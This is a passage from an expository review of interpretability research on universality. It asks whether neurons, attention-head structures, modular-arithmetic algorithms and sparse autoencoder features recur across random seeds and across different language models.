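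A neuron can go unmatched even when the other model represents the same information, because that model may spread the information over several neurons. Suppose a neuron in model *a* responds only to French text, and model *b* spreads the same information evenly over *n* neurons, each of which also carries *n* − 1 unrelated signals of equal strength. If each neuron simply adds its signals, the French neuron's correlation with each of the *n* neurons is 1/√*n*. With 16 neurons that is 0.25, well below the threshold even before the baseline is subtracted. But if the 16 neurons mix their signals in different proportions, a suitable weighted sum of their outputs recovers the French signal perfectly.

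There is some evidence that this happens often. Gurnee and colleagues cite research, mostly on image networks, which found that networks from different seeds represent information in the same low-dimensional spaces but divide those spaces among their neurons differently. The bell curves are also consistent with this, since a sum of many unrelated signals tends to follow one. But a neuron that does nothing useful might also produce a bell curve, and other studies that they cite found very low similarity between networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also warns that the search may have missed universal features because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Later researchers have therefore compared dictionary features instead of neurons.

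An unmatched neuron could therefore be part of a shared mechanism that the other models arrange differently, part of a mechanism that only its own model has, or useless. Correlations between single neurons can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could instead look for a combination of neurons in the other models that reproduces the neuron's output, and ablate the neuron to see whether anything changes. They would have to measure the ablation's effect on specific behaviours as well as on average loss.

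The five models had the same design and training data, so the unmatched neurons can't reflect differences in either. Finding out how training data shapes a model's mechanisms would require comparing models trained on different data.

### Predictions that depend on the seed

Differences between seeds affect what the models predict as well as how they are built inside. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at many points during training. For each piece of text, they took the probabilities *p* and *q* that two models assigned to every possible next token *t*, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

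KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*))

This quantity is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they disagree more. Its average over pairs of seeds and over text measures how much the seed changes a model's predictions.

At the start of training, the models made similar predictions because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between about steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as each learned how common the various tokens are. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they were beginning to use context, even though their predictions of real text kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

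By the end of training, the predictions of models trained from different seeds were most similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", and less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, their predictions were less similar than they had been before training.

Many of the universal neurons respond to things that any model of English text needs to track, such as common word fragments, commas and position in the text. These neurons plausibly support the predictions on which seeds agree, while something else explains the disagreements, but neither study tests this. Where seeds disagree about rare tokens, the cause may be mostly accidents of training rather than any distinct mechanism, because a model sees few examples of these tokens. The larger models also converged more, which suggests that some of the variation may disappear with scale, although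 410 million weights is far too few to show how today's models behave.

### Similar plans built from different heads

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared structures larger than single neurons across seeds, using terms from developmental biology. They trained a very small model from four seeds. The model has 3 million weights and two layers with eight attention heads each, and it has no neurons of the kind Gurnee and colleagues studied.

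For each token in its context and each head, they estimated a susceptibility. They made small random changes to the head's weights and checked whether the changes that hurt the model overall also made that token less likely. If so, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps predict the token. If those changes made the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably hinders that prediction. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head. They then used a standard program to draw a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

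The map of the first seed has a long, thin body with different types of token in different regions. Spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces form a fin that sticks out of the body. Until they saw the fin, Wang and colleagues did not know that the model treats these tokens differently. The maps of the other three seeds are very similar, with the same types of token in the same regions and a fin in each.

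The attention heads that perform induction differ between seeds. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, relying on another head that tracks the previous token. Two of the seeds have two heads of each type, and the other two have one of each. It doesn't matter which head in a layer performs a function, because swapping two heads in the same layer doesn't change the model's output. The number of heads could matter, because ablating one induction head might disable induction in a model that has only one but merely weaken it in a model with two.

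A shared shape is also easier to get than it looks. In the first seed, a single axis accounts for 95% of the variation in the susceptibilities. It orders tokens by how far the heads as a whole support or oppose them, and it gives the map its long body. The axis associated with the induction heads accounts for less than 3%, and the components that set the fin apart account for even less. Two models could therefore have very similar maps and still differ in details that matter. But the fin appears in all four seeds even though it depends on so little of the variation, which makes it better evidence for a shared plan than the shape of the body.

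The most obvious difference between seeds was in how the fin develops. In the first two seeds, some of the spacing tokens separate from the body partway through training, but in the other two they don't appear to. Wang and colleagues say that they did not examine the other seeds as closely as the first and don't know the cause. They also note a tension between wanting universality and wanting to notice meaningful differences between seeds. Leaving the differences unexplained is a much smaller fault than omitting them would have been, because anyone can investigate them using the published maps for all four seeds.

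The difference may be one of timing. Wang and colleagues compared the seeds after the same numbers of training steps, but each seed reaches each stage of development at a slightly different time. In the other two seeds, the tokens might have separated from the body and rejoined it between two of the four maps. Comparing the seeds by stage, as embryologists do with frogs, or drawing maps more often would settle the question.

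Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this ability developed at similar points in training. But the head that attends most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others, a difference that relabelling the heads cannot remove. A head in layer 4 can use the results of layer 3, so the two groups of models may work out the meaning in different ways. Rivière and Trott suggest that one ability may have several mechanistic solutions. They ablated heads only in the main release of the model, where the important heads are in layer 3, so they did not test whether the layer 4 heads in the other seeds do the same job.

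## Addition in small networks and in language models

Researchers can more easily determine whether networks reach the same result in the same way when the task is very simple, because they can check an explanation against every possible input. They often study addition modulo *p*, in which numbers wrap around after *p* − 1, as hours do on a clock. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

### Adding with waves

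In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

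The trained network adds by rotation. Write *a* and *b* for the inputs and *c* for a possible answer. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the network converts *a* into cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. Its attention heads and neurons then multiply these values and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

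cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The result is the point on the circle for *a* + *b*. The last step compares this point with the point for each possible answer, which gives *c* the score

score(*c*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies and each *α*ₖ is a positive weight. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

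This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five such terms, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the network's output hurt its performance, while removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%.

They also trained four more networks that differed only in their random seeds. All four add in the same way but use different frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. No frequency occurs in more than two of the five networks. A description of only what all five have in common would therefore include the formula for the score but no values of *k*.

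### Two networks that add modulo 7

A smaller case shows the effect of that omission. Suppose one network adds modulo 7 using only the frequency *k* = 1, and another uses only *k* = 3. The score of an answer depends only on its distance from the correct one, so a short table covers every addition problem. The last two columns show averaged scores for networks that weight more than one frequency equally.

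| Answer is off by | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 1 and 3 | *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.901 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| 2 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 0.200 | −0.167 |
| 3 | −0.901 | −0.223 | −0.562 | −0.167 |

Both single-frequency networks score the right answer highest, but the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 1 in the first network and by 2 in the second, scoring 0.623 in both. If random noise disturbs the scores while the networks are adding 3 and 5, the first network's most common wrong answers will be 0 and 2, and the second's will be 3 and 6. The shared algorithm explains why both networks succeed, but predicting their likely mistakes also requires knowing the frequency each one uses.

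In the real network, Nanda and colleagues calculate that an answer off by 8 would score 0.998 with frequency 14 alone, almost as much as the right answer. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly distinguishes it from the right one. If all five waves had equal weight, its average score would be 0.28. Disabling only frequency 35 would raise that average to 0.60, but would have no effect on a network that never used this frequency.

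The modulo 7 example is still extreme, because trained networks rarely rely on a single frequency and an intact network hardly ever makes mistakes. As the last column shows, if a network gives every frequency equal weight, all the wrong answers tie, so it has no characteristic mistake. How much the individual details matter therefore depends on the network and on whether anyone wants to know how it behaves when something goes wrong.

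### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also differ in how they combine the waves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. In networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, they found a different procedure, which they called the "Pizza".

The Pizza also starts by placing *a* and *b* on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This method avoids multiplying the inputs, which is hard to do without attention that varies. Its weakness is that when *a* and *b* lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. For one frequency, the score is

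|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks it by an amount that depends on the distance between the inputs.

With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1 again, 5 + 5 and 0 + 3 both equal 3. In a Clock, the correct answer scores 0.377 higher than the next-best answer for both sums. In a Pizza, the margin is still 0.377 for 5 + 5 but only 0.084 for 0 + 3, so a little noise is much more likely to spoil the second sum. Whether a network uses a Clock or a Pizza therefore determines which sums it is most likely to get wrong, while the most likely wrong answer depends on the frequency.

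Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in a trained network. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network answered only 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle but 91.4% with three, because inputs that lie opposite each other on one circle usually don't on another. A network with ordinary attention, which used the Clock, answered every question correctly with three circles.

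They then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. Those with little variable attention mostly became Pizzas and those with a lot mostly became Clocks, though wider networks needed more of it to become Clocks. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Networks trained on the same task with nearly the same design can therefore use different algorithms, and a researcher who examined only one design would have no reason to suspect this.

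Even this comparison covers only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues tested whether each network's embeddings arrange the inputs in clean circles, and 34.31% of the one-layer networks passed, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of the networks with two, three and four layers. The main plots for one-layer networks leave out those that failed, but an appendix plots them and shows two examples. In one, the numbers lie roughly along a line. In the other, they trace a three-dimensional curve like those produced by combining waves of different frequencies. The test requires each of the four main directions in the embedding to follow a single wave, so some of the rejected networks may still add with waves. But the two named algorithms explain only about a third of the one-layer networks and a much smaller share of the deeper ones.

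### Competing accounts of permutation networks

Addition modulo *p* is an example of a group, a set of things that can be combined in pairs under certain rules. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks learn all such operations in the same way.

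Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that has the Clock as a special case. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, each frequency gives a representation made up of rotations. In their account, a network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* a score that is highest when the product matches the matrix for *c*. A group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any selection from the list that is enough to identify the answer.

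They examined seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds for each combination, and reported that every network used this algorithm. But the networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. In 50 further runs on the rearrangements of five objects, the most common were the "sign" representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared.

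Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two universality claims. Strong universality means that networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, and the researchers found evidence against it. Weak universality means that networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, and the researchers considered their evidence for it compelling. This careful distinction let them report what the networks share without hiding how they differ. The next study challenged their account of the shared algorithm.

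In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the rearrangements into a few classes of equal size, called cosets, and its input was almost constant within each class.

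In their account, one neuron outputs zero whenever the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to place 5, and a positive number in half of the other cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs a positive number in the remaining cases, so a positive output from either neuron shows that object 1 is not in place 5. Pairs like this for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any rearrangement. Stander and colleagues tested the account by replacing the neurons' usual response, which turns negative inputs into zero, with one that makes them positive. A single neuron can then cover the cases that previously required two, and the networks' loss fell, as the account predicts.

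The two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, so their disagreement came from their analyses. Chughtai and colleagues correctly found that the networks share a property: each neuron's weights belong to a single representation. They inferred from this that the networks multiply matrices, and supported the inference with ablations. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence fitted the coset account equally well, and could not reproduce the rest.

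In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by finding structure that both had missed. In these networks, the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation of the permutations of five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of their 25 ordered pairs. A neuron built from such vectors automatically has both the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one Stander and colleagues noticed.

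Their unity looks like a discovery, because they reached it by describing the networks in more detail. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to find that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. The extra detail explained this too, because the other representation needs a set of at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons, while the standard one needs 25.

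Wu and colleagues also tested their account unusually strictly, by turning it into a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If the account describes the network well, this minimum should be close to the true accuracy. They ran the program on 100 networks trained from different starting weights. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation.

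All 100 networks had both properties from the earlier studies, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. Many of the others departed from their account in specific ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Others used inconsistent weights across the pairs, and these had a higher loss and larger weights than the networks that fit the account. A list of the properties common to all 100 networks would not have shown this division, even though it is associated with a difference in performance.

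### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both classes. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so it has no such classes. McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron that follows a single wave responds instead to an approximate class, a set of numbers that lie close together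 when one counts round the circle in steps of a certain size. Neurons with different frequencies use different steps, and the network picks the answer that their classes have in common.

To compare neurons, they relabel the numbers so that every frequency becomes 1. For the two networks that add modulo 7, listing the numbers in steps of 5 (0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2) makes a wave with *k* = 3 rise and fall once along the list, as a wave with *k* = 1 does in the usual order. After the relabelling, the two networks are identical, and the closest wrong answer in each is one step away. But in the original numbers, one step is a difference of 1 in the first network and 2 in the second. The relabelling therefore shows what the networks share but removes the information that predicts their mistakes, unless the researcher also records the step size.

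Part of this unity is a real discovery, because simply renaming the Clock and the Pizza could not produce the following results. The theory predicts that networks need only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues tested this on Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, over moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies closely followed logarithmic curves. Earlier work had found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every possible frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either depth or a trainable embedding makes a network learn far fewer.

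The rest of the unity comes from leaving out detail. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their results "abstract away the low-level details of how weights compute activations". They compare the abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links that can be implemented with different data structures. The comparison is fair as long as the implementations give the same results. Intact Clocks and Pizzas do, but a Pizza, unlike a Clock, has trouble with inputs that lie opposite each other. The common template may be the best available explanation of why networks can add, but predicting where a particular network will fail first still requires knowing its frequencies and how it combines them.

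### When the difference comes from the analysis

Researchers can also see differences where networks are alike. Networks that multiply modulo *p* initially looked very different from those that add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduced two measures of how networks learn modular arithmetic, and found that one worked well for addition and the other for multiplication. Addition networks often concentrated on a few frequencies, while multiplication networks more typically showed a bias towards either cosines or sines.

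*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity of multiplication networks to the way researchers had broken down the weights, into waves over the numbers in their usual order. That order suits addition. For multiplication, it helps to write each number as a power. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the weights in terms of the exponents again revealed a few clear frequencies, because the networks had turned multiplication into addition.

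The unifying description is just as detailed as the old one and much simpler. It also extends the range of networks described as adding with waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends that range too, since it found waves combined through trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. Researchers who fail to find a shared mechanism may therefore just be looking for it in the wrong terms.

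### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn many things from text, including ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around. Researchers have published at least three accounts of how the models add, and the titles of two seem to contradict each other.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three medium-sized models. They fitted the models' activations for each number with a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. The helix combines waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a part that grows steadily with the number. They replaced the activations with the fitted versions to check that the models could still add. They propose that the models use a version of the Clock to combine the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*.

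Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They used interventions to locate the components that matter for arithmetic, then examined individual neurons. Many of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range or its digits fit a certain pattern. One neuron fell under two such rules. They conclude that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and get the right answer by combining many rough heuristics.

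The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced its circuits with a more elaborate tool. They replaced the model's fully connected layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network with sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder (*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*). Some of these features work like entries in a lookup table. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. According to Anthropic, a separate path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the model combines this estimate with the last digit.

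Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement between the first two accounts, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But their methods led them to look for different things: Kantamneni and Tegmark for a pattern across all numbers in whole sets of activations, and Nikankin and colleagues for a rule that described each neuron. Claude's case is harder to interpret because both the model and the method were different.

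The descriptions are also closer than their names suggest. Let *s* be the sum of two numbers. A perfect detector for sums that end in 5, which outputs 1 for those sums and 0 for all others, equals

(1/10) Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*s* − 5)/10)

with *k* running from 0 to 9. This is the same kind of sum that the small networks use to score an answer. A complete set of waves makes a lookup table, and any table of last digits can be split into waves. A neuron that responds to a range of results may likewise be responding to the peak of a slow wave.

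The tools may also favour one description over the other. A wave is nonzero for almost every number, so a method that rewards sparse features will tend to split it into detectors for particular digits. A method that fits waves can describe any set of digit detectors if it uses enough waves. A good fit with only a few waves is therefore much better evidence for the trigonometric account than a good fit with many.

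Even so, the lookup-table and Clock accounts are distinct, because they predict different mistakes. If the model relies on a lookup table, disabling the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 should cause errors mainly on sums such as 36 + 59, while the model should still manage 34 + 52. If the model adds with a Clock, removing the wave that repeats every ten numbers should cause errors across all the last digits in a regular pattern. Running both experiments on one model would show which account better predicts how it fails, and repeating them on a second model would show whether the same is true there.

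## Sparse autoencoder features matched across models

Researchers looking for structure that language models share often compare dictionary features instead of neurons. Dictionary features are usually easier to interpret, but a failed match between them is harder to explain because, unlike neurons, they are part of a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations and not part of the model itself. If a feature has no match in another model's dictionary, the cause may be a difference between the models or between the dictionaries.

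### Pairing features that have no common order

The entries in a dictionary come in no particular order, so the 500th entry in one has no special connection to the 500th in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a shuffled dictionary, which does exactly the same job as the original but would seem to have little in common with it if the two were compared line by line. Anyone comparing dictionaries therefore has to work out which entries correspond.

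When two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare their feature directions directly, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This doesn't work across models because the individual numbers in their activations don't correspond. The activations may also differ in length. A layer of Pythia-70m outputs 512 numbers per token, and a layer of Pythia-160m outputs 768. Researchers instead pair features by how closely their activations correlate on the same text, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. This requires models that split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons.

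Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, used this method on pairs of related models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Their main Pythia dictionaries have 32,768 features each, and their Gemma dictionaries have 16,384. For each feature in one model, they picked the most correlated feature in the other, using about 30,000 tokens of web text for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma.

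This method pairs every feature, including those with no real counterpart, so Lan and colleagues discarded the poor pairs. They dropped a pair if a feature's five strongest activations included a space, a line break, a common punctuation mark or a padding token. They also required the two features to share at least one token among their top five. They then reduced the remaining matches to one-to-one pairs, because several features often had the same partner. A later version of the paper, with the more modest title *Quantifying Feature Space Universality*, also drops pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

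### How much of a dictionary the score covers

For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, a typical example, the token filters left 8,170 pairs out of a possible 32,768, and the one-to-one rule left 4,796. Any similarity score for these two layers therefore covers 14.6% of the dictionary. Across all the Pythia layer pairs that Lan and colleagues list, between 1,880 and 7,553 pairs were kept (about 6% to 23%), with an average of 13%. For the two 2-billion-weight Gemma models, between 1,266 and 4,650 were kept (about 8% to 28%), with an average of 18%. The text of the paper gives a range of 10–30% and a typical value of 20%, which slightly overstates the share kept for the Pythia models. For the one pair of Llama layers they compared, 7% remained.

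Lan and colleagues scored the remaining pairs in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the combinations of coordinates in the two models that correlate most strongly across the paired features, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between features, and gives a high score if features that lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other. Both methods use the features' directions, while the pairing used their activations, so a high score isn't simply a result of how the pairs were chosen. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random.

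One of the clearest results comes from comparing layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The SVCCA score is 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score is only 0.195, although random pairs score close to zero. Nearly all the layer pairs tested scored above the random baseline on both measures, apart from those involving a model's first layer. The selected features therefore have a related arrangement in the two models, but the distances between them agree much less well.

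They also scored groups of features that share a topic. Between the two Pythia layers above, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA and 228 pairs of time features scored 0.59, while random pairings within those groups scored 0.15 and 0.05. The six groups they report for these layers contain about 360 different features, or 1% of the dictionary. In one comparison of the two smaller Gemma models, the 21 pairs of country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairing.

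The choice of filter can change a score substantially. The SVCCA score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues applied the one-to-one rule. This was an extreme case, and most scores changed much less. In a separate test on a one-layer model, dropping features that respond to full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping features that respond to seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, which shows that the filter removes a particular group of features that match badly.

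Some of the discarded features may still represent something real. Lan and colleagues point out that a model can gather information about a phrase at the punctuation mark that ends it. A feature in one model might be active on exclamation marks after names, and a feature in the other on exclamation marks after words for food. Pairing them would be a mistake, but each could represent something its model uses. The filter discards both because the method can't pair them reliably. This isn't evidence that they are unimportant or that the other model lacks them.

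Lan and colleagues publish the counts, say that many regions of the two feature spaces do not match, and leave open whether the models or the dictionaries are responsible. A reader who remembered only the original title and a score of 0.70 would be much more likely than they are to mistake the shared part for the whole.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose removed one of those possible causes by keeping the model fixed. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. Any difference between the dictionaries then had to come from the autoencoders.

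Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Each feature has decoder weights, which are its direction, and encoder weights, which determine when it is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by either set of weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

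Those two results differ in the model as well as the dictionary size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied the size on Pythia-160M alone and found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap, and allowing more features to be active at once reduced it. Most of their dictionaries used TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. On GPT-2, an older design that penalises the sum of feature strengths produced more overlap than TopK, as did a variant called Gated. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had reported that over 90% of features recurred.

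When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary, or some 11,500, appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell more and more slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

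### What a missing feature is evidence of

If a feature can be missing from a second dictionary of the same model, its absence from another model's dictionary is weak evidence that the other model lacks it. Lan and colleagues' checks on their own method illustrate this. The table gives the share of feature pairs that passed their filters in several comparisons.

| Models compared | Dictionaries | Pairs kept |
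|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Both trained on about 8 billion tokens | 6–23% |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | Both 16,384 features | About 50% |
| Pythia-70m and itself | One trained on 8.2 billion tokens, one on 100 million tokens of different text | 4.6% |
| Pythia-70m and itself | 32,768 and 16,384 features, 100 million tokens each | 3.5% |
| Pythia-70m and a copy with random weights | Both trained on 100 million tokens | 1% |

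Taken at face value, the similarity scores make Pythia-70m more similar to Pythia-160m than to itself. This is probably because Lan and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on about 1% as much text as the published ones, and those dictionaries captured features less well. Even so, the model itself did not change between these comparisons. The low figure for random weights is also less striking than it looks, because comparisons using these briefly trained dictionaries kept only 2–4% of pairs even when the models had their real weights.

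A feature's absence from a dictionary is weaker evidence that the model lacks it when dictionaries often miss that feature. Suppose a researcher thinks model B is equally likely to have or lack a certain feature, and that any one dictionary for B would include the feature half the time if B has it. If the feature is missing from one dictionary, there is still a one in three chance that B has it. If it is missing from five independently trained dictionaries, the chance falls to 3%. But if each dictionary would include the feature only one time in ten, which is plausible for a rare feature, the chance after five absences is still 37%.

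Matches can also come from the dictionaries rather than the models. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, a published collection of dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope. The shared seed should matter little between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose layers differ in size, but it could inflate the similarity between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. Papers can easily omit the seed, and readers who don't know it can't tell whether such a match reflects anything about the models.

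### The case for demanding consistent features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same problem, arguing that researchers should treat consistency across training runs as an essential test of a sparse autoencoder. If every run produces different features, nobody can reuse the work of interpreting them, and circuits built from them are hard to replicate. Steering a model or deleting a capability through a feature also assumes that the feature is stable.

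Their measure of consistency pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity:

consistency = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|

where *n* is the number of features, *a*ᵢ is a direction in one dictionary, and *b*ᵢ is its partner under the pairing that makes the total as large as possible. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for a layer of Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

This figure is an average similarity, while the 42% from Paulo and Belrose is the share of features above a threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of autoencoder, which makes 0.80 a best case rather than a typical result. In one of their comparisons, about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated how close the two features' descriptions were in meaning at 8.3 out of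 10. The other 17%, about 2,700 features, had average ratings between 1.7 and 4.1. The two teams also disagree about which autoencoders are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK to be among the best types, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the older design. They tested different models and settings, and the disagreement appears to be unresolved.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose each activation vector is exactly a sum of *k* directions from a fixed set, and no two different combinations of *k* directions give the same vector. Then, with enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that reproduce the vectors perfectly must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The number of examples the theorem uses is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* dictionary entries. For 16,384 entries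 with three active at a time, that is about 10²⁴ examples, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Their small simulations suggest that consistency may well require far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a language model.

### Noise or rare structure?

A researcher who accepts this argument might keep only the features that recur. Whether that removes noise or something real depends on why the others failed to recur. Simulations can help answer this because the experimenter knows the true features. One simulation by Song and colleagues found low consistency despite high accuracy. The data contained 80 true features and the dictionary had room for 160. The dictionary's entries matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two such dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. Because the dictionaries had more entries than they needed, different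 runs settled on different good approximations of the same features.

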